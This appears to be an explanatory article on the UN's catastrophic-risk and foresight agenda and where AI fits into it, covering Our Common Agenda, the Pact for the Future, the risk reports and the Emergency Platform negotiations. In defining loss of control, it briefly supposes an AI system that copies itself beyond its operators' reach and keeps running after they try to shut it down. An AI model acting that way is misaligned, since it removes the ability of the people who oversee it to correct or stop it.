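# AI in the UN's global catastrophic risk and foresight agenda

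## What are the UN's risk and foresight documents, and which of them bind anyone?

Since 2021, the United Nations has produced a series of documents about dangers that could harm a large part of humanity, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first was *Our Common Agenda*, a report in which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed reforms of international cooperation. Policy briefs followed in 2023, then the Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, and then two editions of a survey-based Global Risk Report. None is a treaty or places new legal obligations on governments. They still differ a good deal in weight, because some contain the proposals of one official, others the opinions of survey respondents, and others the promises of governments.

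### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that would severely harm a large part of humanity, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The survivors of such a pandemic could rebuild, but humanity could not recover from extinction. In the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres gave the example of the nuclear age, in which humanity "acquired the power to bring about its own extinction".

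Two more terms come from AI research and policy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that qualifies at its release may not two years later. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This would happen if, for example, a system copied itself onto computers its operators could not reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down.

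UN officials use looser language. In 2021 Guterres called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but said the world could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. Three years later there was still no official definition. For its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) adopted a working definition of a global risk as an event or condition with a "significant negative impact" on a large portion of humanity and the planet. This threshold is lower than catastrophe, and the report's 28 risks include a widespread debt crisis and a long period of economic stagnation. So when the UN ranks AI among "global risks", it is not claiming that AI might kill a large share of humanity.

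Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures in order to plan for them. The UN Futures Lab's *UN Strategic Foresight Guide* (2023) contrasts it with forecasting, which uses historical data to make predictions. People who practise foresight look for early signs of change that official statistics may not pick up for some time, then test their plans against very different scenarios. In Cambodia, UN staff and civil society groups that respond to disasters searched together for new kinds of emergency to include in their contingency plans, especially ones unrelated to climate. Participants in such an exercise don't have to believe that a given scenario will happen. The exercise succeeds if they discover that a plan that looked sound would fail in one of the scenarios.

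### From *Our Common Agenda* to the second Global Risk Report

In a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member governments asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded with a report dated 5 August 2021, which he launched before the General Assembly on 10 September (United Nations, 2021). He drew many of his arguments from the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its second year. His proposals included a regular report on global risks, a Futures Lab, an Emergency Platform (a set of protocols for convening a UN-led response to a large crisis, not a standing body), a Declaration on Future Generations, a Global Digital Compact, and a Summit of the Future at which governments could take up these ideas.

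Guterres had wanted the summit in September 2023, but it took place a year later. Before the summit, he issued policy briefs that each developed one proposal in more detail. The second brief in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* series (March 2023) covered the Emergency Platform and was an input to the summit preparations.

Heads of state and government met in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 and adopted the Pact for the Future. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology and AI, and the Declaration on Future Generations, which covers duties to people not yet born.

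The first Global Risk Report came out after the summit. The UN ran its survey between February and May 2024 and told respondents in the questionnaire that the report would appear before the leaders met (United Nations, 2024). It was published in July 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Governments therefore settled the Pact before the survey's findings were public, and the responses were more than a year old when the report appeared. Guterres conceded in the preface that circumstances had changed since the UN collected the data.

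He also promised a second edition by December 2026, much sooner than under the five-year schedule he had proposed in 2021. The UN released it on 15 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). For this edition, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries.

The UN's report is easy to confuse with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which has an almost identical name and is also based on a perception survey of about 1,300 respondents. The Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, has published its report every year for two decades. The Forum's report has no connection with the Pact or with anything else that governments agreed at the UN.

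| Document | Date | Whose words or views | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda* | August 2021 | The Secretary-General | None: proposals |
| Policy briefs | 2023 | The Secretary-General | None: proposals in more detail |
| Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations | September 2024 | Member governments | Political commitments, not a treaty |
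| First Global Risk Report | Survey in 2024, published July 2025 | 1,111 survey respondents | None: opinions, with a few promises by the Secretary-General |
| Second Global Risk Report | 15 September 2026 | 1,300 survey respondents | None: opinions |

### Proposals, opinions and commitments

A Secretary-General's report is a set of proposals, some of which he can carry out himself. Guterres divided part of *Our Common Agenda* this way, with one list for the Secretariat (the UN's own staff) and the wider UN system, and another "for Member States' consideration". His office founded the Futures Lab without a vote. He offered to set up the Emergency Platform together with governments, and wrote that any decisions about the UN's main bodies were for member states. His proposals take effect without further agreement only where he controls the staff and money, and a successor can drop even those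 after his second term ends on 31 December 2026.

The UN's perception surveys collect opinions. The UN kept 1,111 responses from the first survey, including one each from officials of 83 of its 193 member states. The others came mainly from civil society groups, academics and risk specialists, companies and UN employees. Of all respondents, 46 per cent were in Europe and Northern America. The organisers picked people with professional experience in risk, but the UN told them they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk to answer. A high score for AI in such a survey is evidence that people who work on risk are worried, but it is not a technical finding that the danger is large.

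The UN defends the method by arguing that perceptions shape which actions leaders take and which policies people will support. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify reading the results as measurements of danger. Journalists have sometimes overstated the results. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprinted UN News story, attributes the views of 1,300 respondents to the whole world. The UN's own summary of the same results still ranks inaction on climate change first in importance. War had risen the most on a different question, about how soon respondents expected each risk to strike.

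The Pact and its annexes carry more weight because governments negotiated the wording and then adopted it in their own name. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) opens with the words "We, the Heads of State and Government". Its preamble closes with "Declare the following", whereas in a treaty such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, the parties "have agreed as follows". A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. The Pact is not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it and no court can order a government to honour it.

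A political commitment can still change what people do, as the sentence "The UN should lead a joint response when a global shock strikes" illustrates. Guterres said much the same in 2021 when he proposed the Emergency Platform, but he was making a request that no government had to answer. Respondents to the first survey came close to the same view when they chose joint action by several governments more often than any other response to global risks. But a finance minister could share that opinion and still refuse to pay for joint action.

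Governments took up the same subject in Action 54 of the Pact, which concerns complex global shocks, the UN's term for events that severely disrupt many countries and several sectors at once. Once governments have adopted a text, other governments can quote it back at them, and UN officials can cite it as authority for their work. In the first Global Risk Report, for example, Guterres committed to finishing standard operating procedures for such shocks by December 2025, "in line with Action 54". But Action 54 is not a treaty obligation, so a state does not break international law merely by declining to take part.

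### Who can decide what

The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat. He can make proposals, bring people together and warn the Security Council of threats to peace, but he cannot make rules for governments.

The General Assembly consists of all 193 member states, with one vote each. It adopted the Pact as a resolution, and its resolutions are generally recommendations to governments. They have more force inside the UN, because the Assembly sets the organisation's budget and can instruct the Secretariat. Under UN80, Guterres's current reform programme, member states likewise have the final say on changes to the UN's structure, while the Secretariat has to operate with 21 per cent fewer posts in 2026 (UN News, 2026).

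The Security Council is the main UN body that makes binding decisions. It has fifteen members and is responsible for international peace and security. The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, such as sanctions. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision. None of the documents in the table is a Security Council decision.

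The specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization, are separate organisations with their own founding treaties, members and budgets, each responsible for one field. The Secretary-General can coordinate with them but does not command them.

The UN Futures Lab has no decision-making power. Guterres's executive office set it up in 2023 to help UN staff, and the governments they work with, use foresight in planning and policy. Its programme document for 2025 (UN Futures Lab, 2024) describes a small central hub with staff in New York, Geneva and Nairobi. The hub operates on a project platform that the UN Office for Project Services provides. It trains staff, writes guides, keeps lists of experts and supports a network of about 2,250 foresight practitioners across the UN. It rarely runs a project without a partner. The budget request for 2025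 was just under $1.9 million.

The Lab also built the four scenarios in the first Global Risk Report, using modelling data from the University of Denver. They run to 2050 and differ in how well governments, companies and civil society work together. In the worst, countries abandon their climate commitments, ice shelves collapse and cooperation breaks down. In the best, a worldwide cybersecurity failure leaves billions of people offline, but governments and companies repair it within hours. The United Nations presented the scenarios as planning aids, not predictions.

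## What did Our Common Agenda propose on extreme risks, and where did AI come in?

Before *Our Common Agenda*, most mentions of threats to human survival in UN documents concerned nuclear war. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson found 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive. Of these, 67 (69 per cent) were about nuclear war, and the other 30 covered every other danger as well as existential risk in general. In a summary for Adapt Research, a New Zealand company, they described their search as systematic and concluded that international governance had not given risks of human extinction appropriate attention.

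This count measures how often people wrote about extinction, which is only loosely related to how much they did about it. It would probably miss a paper on autonomous weapons or disease surveillance that never mentioned human survival. With so few mentions, a handful of extra documents on one subject would also change the percentages. Even so, 30 is very few for so large an archive.

Boyd and Wilson wanted member states to press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, like the existing efforts on nuclear war and near-Earth objects such as asteroids. AI was therefore on a published list of neglected existential risks a year before Guterres issued his report.

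### The call to define extreme risks

The United Nations text of *Our Common Agenda* has 131 numbered paragraphs, and Guterres gave five of them to "Addressing major risks". He started from the idea of a global public good, such as control of infectious disease, which benefits everyone but which no state can adequately provide alone. A government that pays for disease surveillance protects its neighbours too, so each government is tempted to let others pay. Guterres argued that when nobody provides such goods, the world gets public "bads" in the form of serious risks. He thought that technological advances, accelerating climate change and the rise of diseases that spread from animals to people had made extreme risks likely on several fronts at once.

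His call to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face" followed from this. The three adjectives suggest three levels of severity, but he didn't say where one ended and the next began. These thresholds matter because they determine which dangers officials study. COVID-19, for example, was clearly a catastrophe if the term only requires severe disruption in most countries, but not if it requires the death of a tenth of humanity.

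Guterres gave two reasons for acting before anyone had settled the definitions. The first was ethical, and he compared it to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm. The second was that preparation costs far less than failure.

He also wanted new preparations to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", since nobody could know which extreme event would come next. This all-hazards approach uses one set of arrangements for every kind of disaster. His examples were another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event and a fast-moving environmental disaster. He ended the list with "something completely different", such as scientific or technological developments gone wrong for lack of ethical and regulatory limits.

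His main proposals build on one another. The Futures Lab would bring together foresight experts from across the UN, assess how major policies might affect the future, and report regularly on long-term trends and catastrophic risks. It would also support the five-yearly risk report, which would draw on existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise. Guterres wanted to link the report to arrangements for governing the risks it covered, so that its warnings could lead to action. The Emergency Platform was for dealing with crises that happened despite these measures.

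Guterres made separate proposals for people not yet born. The UN expected 10.9 billion births over the rest of the century, mostly in Africa and Asia. Besides the Declaration on Future Generations, he suggested a Special Envoy to represent these people within the UN. He also asked governments to consider a new use for the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that had supervised territories on their way to self-government and had been inactive since 1994. It could become a forum that acted on behalf of future generations, and its tasks could include advising on how to manage global risks.

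### How COVID-19 shaped the report

Governments had asked for more than a plan for the next pandemic. In their 2020 declaration, they had promised to prepare for future crises, "including but not limited to public health crises". But Guterres used COVID-19 as his main evidence that international cooperation fails when countries most need it. He warned that the pandemic "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if governments didn't learn from it.

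Guterres also used figures from the pandemic to support his claim that preparation is cheap compared with disaster. World output had fallen by an estimated 3.5 per cent in 2020, and another 124 million people had fallen into extreme poverty. He wrote that a global vaccination drive would cost about $50 billion and could save half a million lives in 2021 and add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025. Governments had still failed to agree on paying for it.

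Guterres's idea for the Emergency Platform also came partly from the pandemic. In the middle of that crisis, he was calling for a task force of vaccine-producing countries, the World Health Organization (WHO), international lenders and others who could deal with the drug manufacturers. The Platform would have settled in advance who should take part. He thought the world still lacked "pre-negotiated ways to convene relevant actors" for economic crises too.

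COVID-19 is just as prominent in the United Nations' illustrated edition. Paired graphics contrast a future of "breakdown" with one of "breakthrough". The breakdown consists of deadly pandemics, an uninhabitable planet and destabilising inequalities. In the pandemic part, the virus keeps mutating, richer countries hoard vaccines and nobody prepares for the next outbreak. The breakdown scenario does not mention AI. Technology has a minor part in it, deepening social divisions while people invent new types of warfare faster than new ways of making peace.

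### The passages on AI

Guterres named artificial intelligence in two paragraphs of the main text, and neither is among the five on major risks.

One is in the chapter on future generations, where he listed "managing new technologies such as artificial intelligence and gene editing" among challenges that would last for several human lifetimes. The others were environmental damage, ageing populations, urbanisation and changes in welfare systems. He didn't explain what AI might do to future generations or why it needed managing.

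The other paragraph is about digital cooperation. Guterres proposed that governments, companies and civil society agree on a Global Digital Compact, and suggested that it cover internet access, the fragmentation of the internet, personal data, human rights online, and discriminatory or misleading content. After these, he added that the Compact "could also promote regulation" of AI, to ensure that "this is aligned with shared global values". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, but Guterres seems to have meant more generally that AI, or the rules for it, should respect principles such as human rights.

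A third passage covers one military use of AI without mentioning AI by name. As part of a new agenda for peace, Guterres called for internationally agreed limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The passage also includes proposals on nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure.

In its paragraphs on major risks, Our Common Agenda comes closest to mentioning AI when it refers to technological developments "gone awry". That phrase could cover loss of control of an AI system, but it could equally cover a laboratory accident or a failed attempt to cool the climate. Secretary-General António Guterres was similarly broad at the launch in September 2021, when, according to the United Nations, he warned that technology was "moving ahead without guard rails".

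Guterres's plans for follow-up keep the same division. A chart in the illustrated edition sorts his proposals under the twelve commitments governments made in 2020. AI regulation comes under "Improve digital cooperation" and autonomous weapons under "Promote peace and prevent conflicts". The Emergency Platform and the risk report come under "Be prepared", along with a long list of health measures. Guterres also suggested separate tracks at the Summit of the Future for digital technology, for peace and security, and for major risks. Under that plan, different diplomats would have discussed AI regulation and extreme risks.

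In Guterres's defence, he was writing fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most governments saw advanced AI as a specialist subject. But the argument that it might threaten human survival was not new, and Boyd and Wilson had put it to the UN's members the year before.

### The reasons for acting on each danger

Guterres also discussed pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons in several parts of the report, but he named or clearly described all three in the paragraphs on major risks. He wrote eight paragraphs on global health and ten on climate and the environment, with detailed requests on both subjects.

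| Danger | Where he discussed it | Reason for acting | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Global public health; major risks | COVID-19 had exposed gaps in international cooperation, at enormous cost | A global vaccination plan; a stronger, better-funded WHO; faster development of tests, drugs and vaccines |
| Climate change | Environment; future generations; major risks | The planet had already warmed by 1.2°C, and some changes could take centuries or longer to reverse | A 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 and net zero by 2050; carbon pricing; $100 billion a year for developing countries |
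| Nuclear weapons | Peace and security; major risks | Humanity could destroy itself, and arms agreements were weakening as major powers lost trust in one another | Stronger commitments not to use the weapons; a time frame for eliminating them |
| AI | Future generations; digital cooperation; autonomous weapons under peace and security | New technology needs managing over the long term and should reflect shared values | Regulation, possibly through the Global Digital Compact; limits on autonomous weapons |

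For each of the three older dangers, Guterres could point to past events or scientific measurements and name an institution or agreement that needed strengthening. WHO depended on donors who earmarked 80 per cent of its $2 billion annual budget, so he asked for money without such conditions. On climate, he urged governments to present more ambitious national plans at regular intervals, as they had already committed to do under the Paris Agreement. On nuclear weapons, he praised the treaty prohibiting them, which had entered into force in January 2021.

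For AI, by contrast, Guterres cited no accident, trend or estimate of possible harm, and he had no existing agreement to build on. The digital section described serious but already familiar dangers: surveillance, manipulation, online harassment of women, and technology companies with great power and little accountability. These are good reasons to regulate digital technology, but they don't explain why a government should prepare for an AI catastrophe, and Guterres didn't claim they did.

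### The disaster-risk office's study

The most direct response to the call for definitions came two years later from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which helps governments limit losses from disasters. Its study, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), quotes Guterres's call at length as one of the reasons for the work. UNDRR did the same when it announced an online discussion of the findings, part of its *Global Risk Dialogue*. UNDRR produced the study jointly with the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, and two organisations that specialise in extreme risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. Only one of the seven authors worked for the UN, and no body of governments adopted the study.

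Stauffer and colleagues set the thresholds that Guterres had left open. They defined a global catastrophic risk as an event that governments and companies together could not control. It might kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or change humanity's future course, but recovery would remain possible. They called the risk existential if recovery would be impossible. They admitted that the 10 per cent figure was arbitrary and noted that some researchers prefer 25 per cent. They put COVID-19 deaths at between 6 and 20 million, or about 0.1 per cent of humanity, so a catastrophe at the 10 per cent threshold would kill about a hundred times as many people.

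They then asked which hazards could grow into disasters on that scale. They started with a catalogue of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council had compiled, and surveyed experts in eight types of hazard, whom they found through groups linked to UNDRR. They used 254 of the responses, along with a literature review and two expert consultations, one before the survey and one after.

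This process yielded a list of ten hazards. The natural and biological ones were volcanic gases and aerosols, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms. The technological ones were nuclear weapons (including the nuclear winter that might follow their use), radiation, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from the "Internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet). The last two were international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

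The ten do not include AI or climate change. Stauffer and colleagues put both in a separate category of "transformative processes" that can create, change or amplify other hazards and make people more vulnerable to them. They called these two processes the most transformative ones. They did not judge AI to be a lesser danger, and warned that it might have pervasive effects worldwide well before anyone built a system with superhuman general intelligence.

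The list of ten hazards includes algal blooms but not AI, largely because of the catalogue the survey started from. The survey asked experts which of the catalogued hazards might escalate, and the catalogue apparently contained no AI hazards, so they could hardly have chosen AI. The study's definition of a hazard would have allowed it, since it covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause loss of life or serious damage. Stauffer and colleagues recognised the gap and suggested that their findings could inform an update of the catalogue.

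The label "transformative process" also fits some AI dangers better than others. It suits the worry that AI will help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, because the AI makes a hazard on the list worse. It fits loss of control less well, because the AI system would itself be the source of the harm.

### Naming risks without defining or ranking them

*Our Common Agenda* delighted some people who worked on existential risk. A summary by finm and ab (2021), *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, was written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They saw signs of unexpectedly strong interest from the UN. They pointed out that Guterres had used the language of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority, and had backed it with concrete proposals for institutions.

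But he used that language loosely. He applied the word "existential" to nuclear weapons, which could conceivably end human life, but he also called large-scale disinformation "an existential risk to humanity". Disinformation can make almost any crisis harder to manage, but it is hard to see how it could cause extinction by itself. A term that covers both doesn't help a government decide what to work on first. Guterres's list of possible extreme events includes both a cyberattack and a nuclear event, but he did not rank the dangers by likelihood or severity.

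There is a reasonable case for leaving the definitions to others, since researchers had been arguing about them for two decades and still are. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned to inform the 2023 study, found several competing definitions, none settled or universally adopted. Some count only extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, while another also includes a disaster that leaves survivors unable to rebuild present living standards. If the Secretary-General had chosen one of these in 2021, he would have used his political influence on an academic dispute.

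He would also have been choosing from a geographically narrow literature. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom had produced almost 65 per cent of the publications they counted, against 3.4 per cent for South America and 1.1 per cent for Africa. Many UN members might have asked why their own researchers had so little part in deciding what counted as a catastrophe.

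In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that requires disaster planners to assess global catastrophic risks, which it defined partly as a threat of "significant harm to human civilization". The law gave American officials a list of examples to start from, including pandemics, nuclear war and threats from emerging technologies, though Sundaram and Mani thought its criteria for choosing them were unclear.

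The missing definitions and rankings mattered more for prevention than for all-hazards response. Response can manage without a ranking, because officials need contact lists, emergency funds and rehearsals whatever happens. Stauffer and colleagues gave some support to this view when they argued that institutions could prepare for unknown dangers by studying what the worst hazards have in common, such as very rapid growth and the ability to overwhelm existing emergency services. Prevention requires governments with limited budgets to choose between hazards, because money for vaccine factories does nothing to stop a nuclear war and little to keep an AI system under human control. *Our Common Agenda* gave them little help in deciding how much to spend on AI.

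## What was the Emergency Platform meant to do, and what did governments agree to?

The Emergency Platform was Guterres's plan for responding to disasters that had not been prevented. When governments discussed *Our Common Agenda* in the General Assembly in early 2022, they liked the idea but wanted to know what would activate a platform, who would pay for it and who would take part. Guterres responded with a policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023), which he launched on 9 March 2023 (Kosolapova, IISD). In it, he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene a platform whenever a large enough shock occurred. In September 2024 governments adopted a text on complex global shocks that does not give him this authority or mention platforms.

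### What counts as a complex global shock

Guterres defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a "significant proportion" of the world's people and has secondary effects in several sectors. He set no minimum number of people or countries. He thought the twenty-first century had already seen at least two such shocks: the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, when problems with food, energy and finance made one another worse for more than a billion people. A complex global shock can therefore be much smaller than a global catastrophe, since the 2022 crisis killed far fewer than the tenth of humanity that Stauffer and colleagues took as their threshold for a catastrophe.

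Some of the world's worst emergencies would still not qualify. Guterres excluded local, national and regional crises without global consequences, and emergencies that one sector could handle alone. In *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), Peter Hoffman, a UN scholar at The New School, considered the civil war in Sudan, where 25 million people needed aid and 11 million had fled their homes within the country. He pointed out that the effects of such a war may be too concentrated in one territory to qualify.

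Guterres gave seven examples of shocks that the world might face:

- large climatic or environmental events that cause major social and economic disruption or environmental damage
- pandemics with cascading secondary effects
- high-impact events involving a biological agent, whether deliberate or accidental
- events that disrupt global flows of goods, people or finance
- large-scale destructive or disruptive activity in cyberspace, or disruption of global digital connectivity
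- a major event in outer space that severely disrupts critical systems on Earth
- unforeseen risks, or "black swan" events

The brief's list has entries for pandemics and climate disasters but not for AI. Elsewhere, Guterres cited rapid technological advances as one reason shocks would become more frequent, but he did not specify which technologies. An AI disaster could fall under the list if it took the form of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen. Any other AI disaster would have to count as an unforeseen risk, although researchers had been warning about loss of control for years.

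Nuclear events are missing too. In 2021 Guterres had listed a nuclear event, a new war and technological developments "gone awry" among the crises to prepare for, but by 2023 all three had been dropped. He did not explain the change, though he may have wanted to avoid the Security Council's remit, since war and nuclear weapons are central to its work. A reactor accident could still count as an environmental event, and a nuclear war would disrupt global flows of goods.

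Guterres presented the seven entries as only some of the possible crises, and he still wanted a mechanism that would work for any type. But officials tend to prepare for the dangers on their lists, and this list gave them no particular reason to rehearse for an AI emergency.

### How a platform would have worked

Suppose a solar storm disabled satellites worldwide, so that ships and aircraft lost navigation signals and payment systems failed. The Secretary-General would first weigh four factors: how severe the harm was, how many people and countries it affected, how many sectors it involved, and whether an existing body could deal with it. If the International Monetary Fund could contain a banking panic, for instance, there would be little need for a platform.

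He would then consult the President of the General Assembly, the national authorities and regional organisations concerned, and the UN agencies, international lenders and other bodies responsible for responding to that kind of crisis. He would consult the President of the Security Council "as appropriate". The decision would then be his, and none of those he consulted could veto it.

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres wrote that a crisis of sufficient scale would trigger the platform automatically. He still described the process as automatic in 2023, which is confusing because the Secretary-General would make the decision after several rounds of consultation. By then he seems to have meant that the Secretary-General would not have to ask the General Assembly for permission each time.

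Once the Secretary-General had decided, UN agencies and other organisations would lend him staff from a roster drawn up in advance. These staff would form a task team, write a response strategy and supply data. He would also choose the participants, who could include willing governments, UN agencies, international lenders, regional bodies, companies, civil society groups and academic experts. After a solar storm, he would presumably want satellite operators, shipping companies and banks as well as governments.

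Every participant would have to commit to something that directly helped the response. This could be money, technical help, a promise to lobby others, or a significant change of policy, such as lifting a ban on exports of spare parts. Guterres wanted to hold participants to these promises but proposed no penalty for breaking them. International organisations would report to him on their part in the joint response but would remain answerable to their own governing bodies.

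A platform would last for a fixed period that depended on the type of shock. The Secretary-General could then let it lapse or extend it "for such time as necessary". He would report regularly to the General Assembly but would not need anyone else's approval for an extension.

These arrangements gave the Secretary-General influence but very little power. He could not give orders to governments, overrule the Security Council, or take over the work of an agency such as the World Health Organization. Each state would keep the main responsibility for people affected by the crisis on its territory. He would have no emergency fund. Existing budgets would cover the initial operating costs, and any large sums would have to come from donors. Guterres described a platform's work as "high-level convening and advocacy". In 2021 a platform could have brought governments and vaccine manufacturers together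 sooner, but it could not have forced a rich country to give up its doses.

Guterres had already tried something similar in April 2022, when he set up a Global Crisis Response Group to deal with the cost-of-living crisis. Six heads of state and government agreed to champion it, and his deputy chaired its steering committee. The General Assembly welcomed the initiative in a resolution the following month. Guterres used the group as a model for the platform, although it also showed that he could convene people in a crisis without standing authority.

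### Objections and replies

Hoffman reported that many governments supported the proposal and that Western and Northern European governments were its most vocal supporters. The strongest critics were China and the G77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, though none seemed to reject the idea entirely. He did not attribute most of the objections to individual governments.

Some developing countries worried that a platform would give outsiders a pretext to interfere in states weakened by a crisis. Guterres replied in the brief that any platform would fully respect the "sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence" of states. The answer was fairly strong because the platform had no means of coercion. But a government in desperate need of aid may still find it hard to refuse the conditions attached, and no wording in a UN document can fully protect it from that pressure.

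Other critics thought the platform would add a layer of bureaucracy, since UN agencies already coordinate emergency work. According to China Daily, Guterres responded that it would not displace or duplicate the work of bodies such as the Security Council, and that decisions would remain with member states. He also argued that existing emergency arrangements mostly cover one sector each, whereas distributing COVID-19 vaccines involved health, trade and finance. But he gave no rule for settling a dispute between the Secretary-General and the head of an agency over how to respond.

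Critics attacked the Secretary-General's discretion from opposite directions. In September 2024 the German blogger Norbert Häring warned that Guterres wanted emergency powers and that the draft Pact would let the Secretary-General declare a global state of emergency on his own (Häring, 2024). This was exaggerated. Even under the original brief, the Secretary-General could convene a meeting but could not suspend anyone's rights or give orders to a government. The draft passage that Häring quoted only asked the Secretary-General to present protocols for governments to consider. His criticism was more justified when applied to the brief's original plan, under which one official could decide that a global shock had occurred and nobody could reverse the decision.

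Others argued that the Secretary-General already had all the authority he needed. They often cited Article 99 of the UN Charter, which allows him to bring threats to peace before the Security Council. Some feared that a formal procedure would weaken him by adding steps to what he could already do. Hoffman, who supports the platform, argues that an agreed procedure would instead make the response faster and more predictable.

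The lack of clear triggers also drew criticism. In *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, Häring (2024) complained that the draft Pact barely explained what a complex global shock was. Some critics wanted fixed numerical thresholds for activating a platform, to keep politics out of the decision. According to Hoffman, Guterres deliberately avoided such thresholds because he thought they could be misleading. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also argued in 2023 that an automatic trigger would not suit a mechanism designed to deal with uncertainty.

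They had good reason to be cautious. A death toll might work as a trigger for pandemics, but the number of hours offline would be more useful for a global internet failure, and nobody can write a measure for a danger that nobody has foreseen. Without an agreed measure, though, a government in the middle of a crisis could not tell whether it qualified for help.

Hoffman expected the G77 and China to object that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries. Debt and inflation, for example, had done disproportionate damage in poorer countries without prompting a comparable response. The negotiators later acknowledged the complaint by adding a sentence saying that complex global shocks hit the poorest people hardest, but they did not lower the threshold for a crisis that affected only poor countries.

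The drafts did not resolve critics' concerns about funding. Some G77 governments wanted whoever caused a shock to pay more towards the response, so that large carbon emitters would contribute more after a climate disaster. None of the drafts included this principle or any new funding. Donors had routinely left 35 to 45 per cent of the UN's humanitarian funding requirements unmet over the previous decade, according to Hoffman, and better coordination alone does not fill a gap of that size.

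### What the think tanks proposed

The Stimson Center called the platform "timely and necessary", but its researchers wanted changes. To improve future responses, Yusuf and colleagues recommended that the UN record what it learned each time it used a platform and collect data broken down by population group. They also discussed sunset clauses, which would end a platform on a set date, and task forces to help decide when to start and stop one. They suggested examining how the UN decides which shocks are global, to counter the bias towards richer countries.

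Hoffman also proposed regular reviews of whether donors had paid what they promised, whether the response had worked, and which crises the Secretary-General had chosen to call complex global shocks. Reviewing those choices would have partly answered the objection to the Secretary-General's discretion. Nobody could have stopped him from convening a platform, but the reviews would have exposed any pattern of ignoring crises in Africa, for example.

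The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, one of the organisations behind the disaster-risk office's study of escalating hazards, published Malou Estier's responses to Guterres's briefs. *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2* concerned the Emergency Platform. *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (2023), on future generations, emphasised preventing global shocks and existential catastrophes. Its practical steps included a more ambitious Futures Lab, a Special Envoy for Future Generations and a declaration on the same subject.

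Prevention matters most for the worst dangers. A platform could help after a pandemic or a cyberattack, because there would still be institutions to coordinate. It would be of no use after human extinction, and of little use if people had permanently lost control of a powerful AI system.

### How the platform disappeared from the Pact

Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on the Pact for the Future and released successive drafts. They renumbered the action on complex global shocks several times as they added and removed other items.

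| Text | Date | What the Secretary-General would do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy brief | March 2023 | Convene an Emergency Platform under a standing authority |
| Zero draft | 26 January 2024 | Write protocols and convene an Emergency Platform when a shock occurs |
| First revision, Action 49 | 14 May 2024 | Write protocols in consultation with governments and convene "emergency platforms" |
| Second revision, Action 55 | 17 July 2024 | Write protocols in consultation with governments, including criteria for starting and ending platforms |
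| Third revision | By 11 September 2024 | Present protocols for governments to consider |
| Fourth revision, Action 56 | 13 September 2024 | Consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |
| Adopted Pact, Action 54 | 22 September 2024 | The same as in the fourth revision |

In his brief, Guterres had suggested wording for the Pact that included a decision to give the Secretary-General standing authority. The negotiators left that decision out of even the zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), in which governments would only "encourage" him to develop protocols and convene a platform. They kept his assurances on sovereignty almost word for word.

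In May they changed "an Emergency Platform" to "emergency platforms". Hoffman explained that the lower case and the plural made it clearer that each crisis would have its own temporary platform and that the UN would not get a new permanent body. The change also partly met the objection that a single mechanism could not fit every kind of shock.

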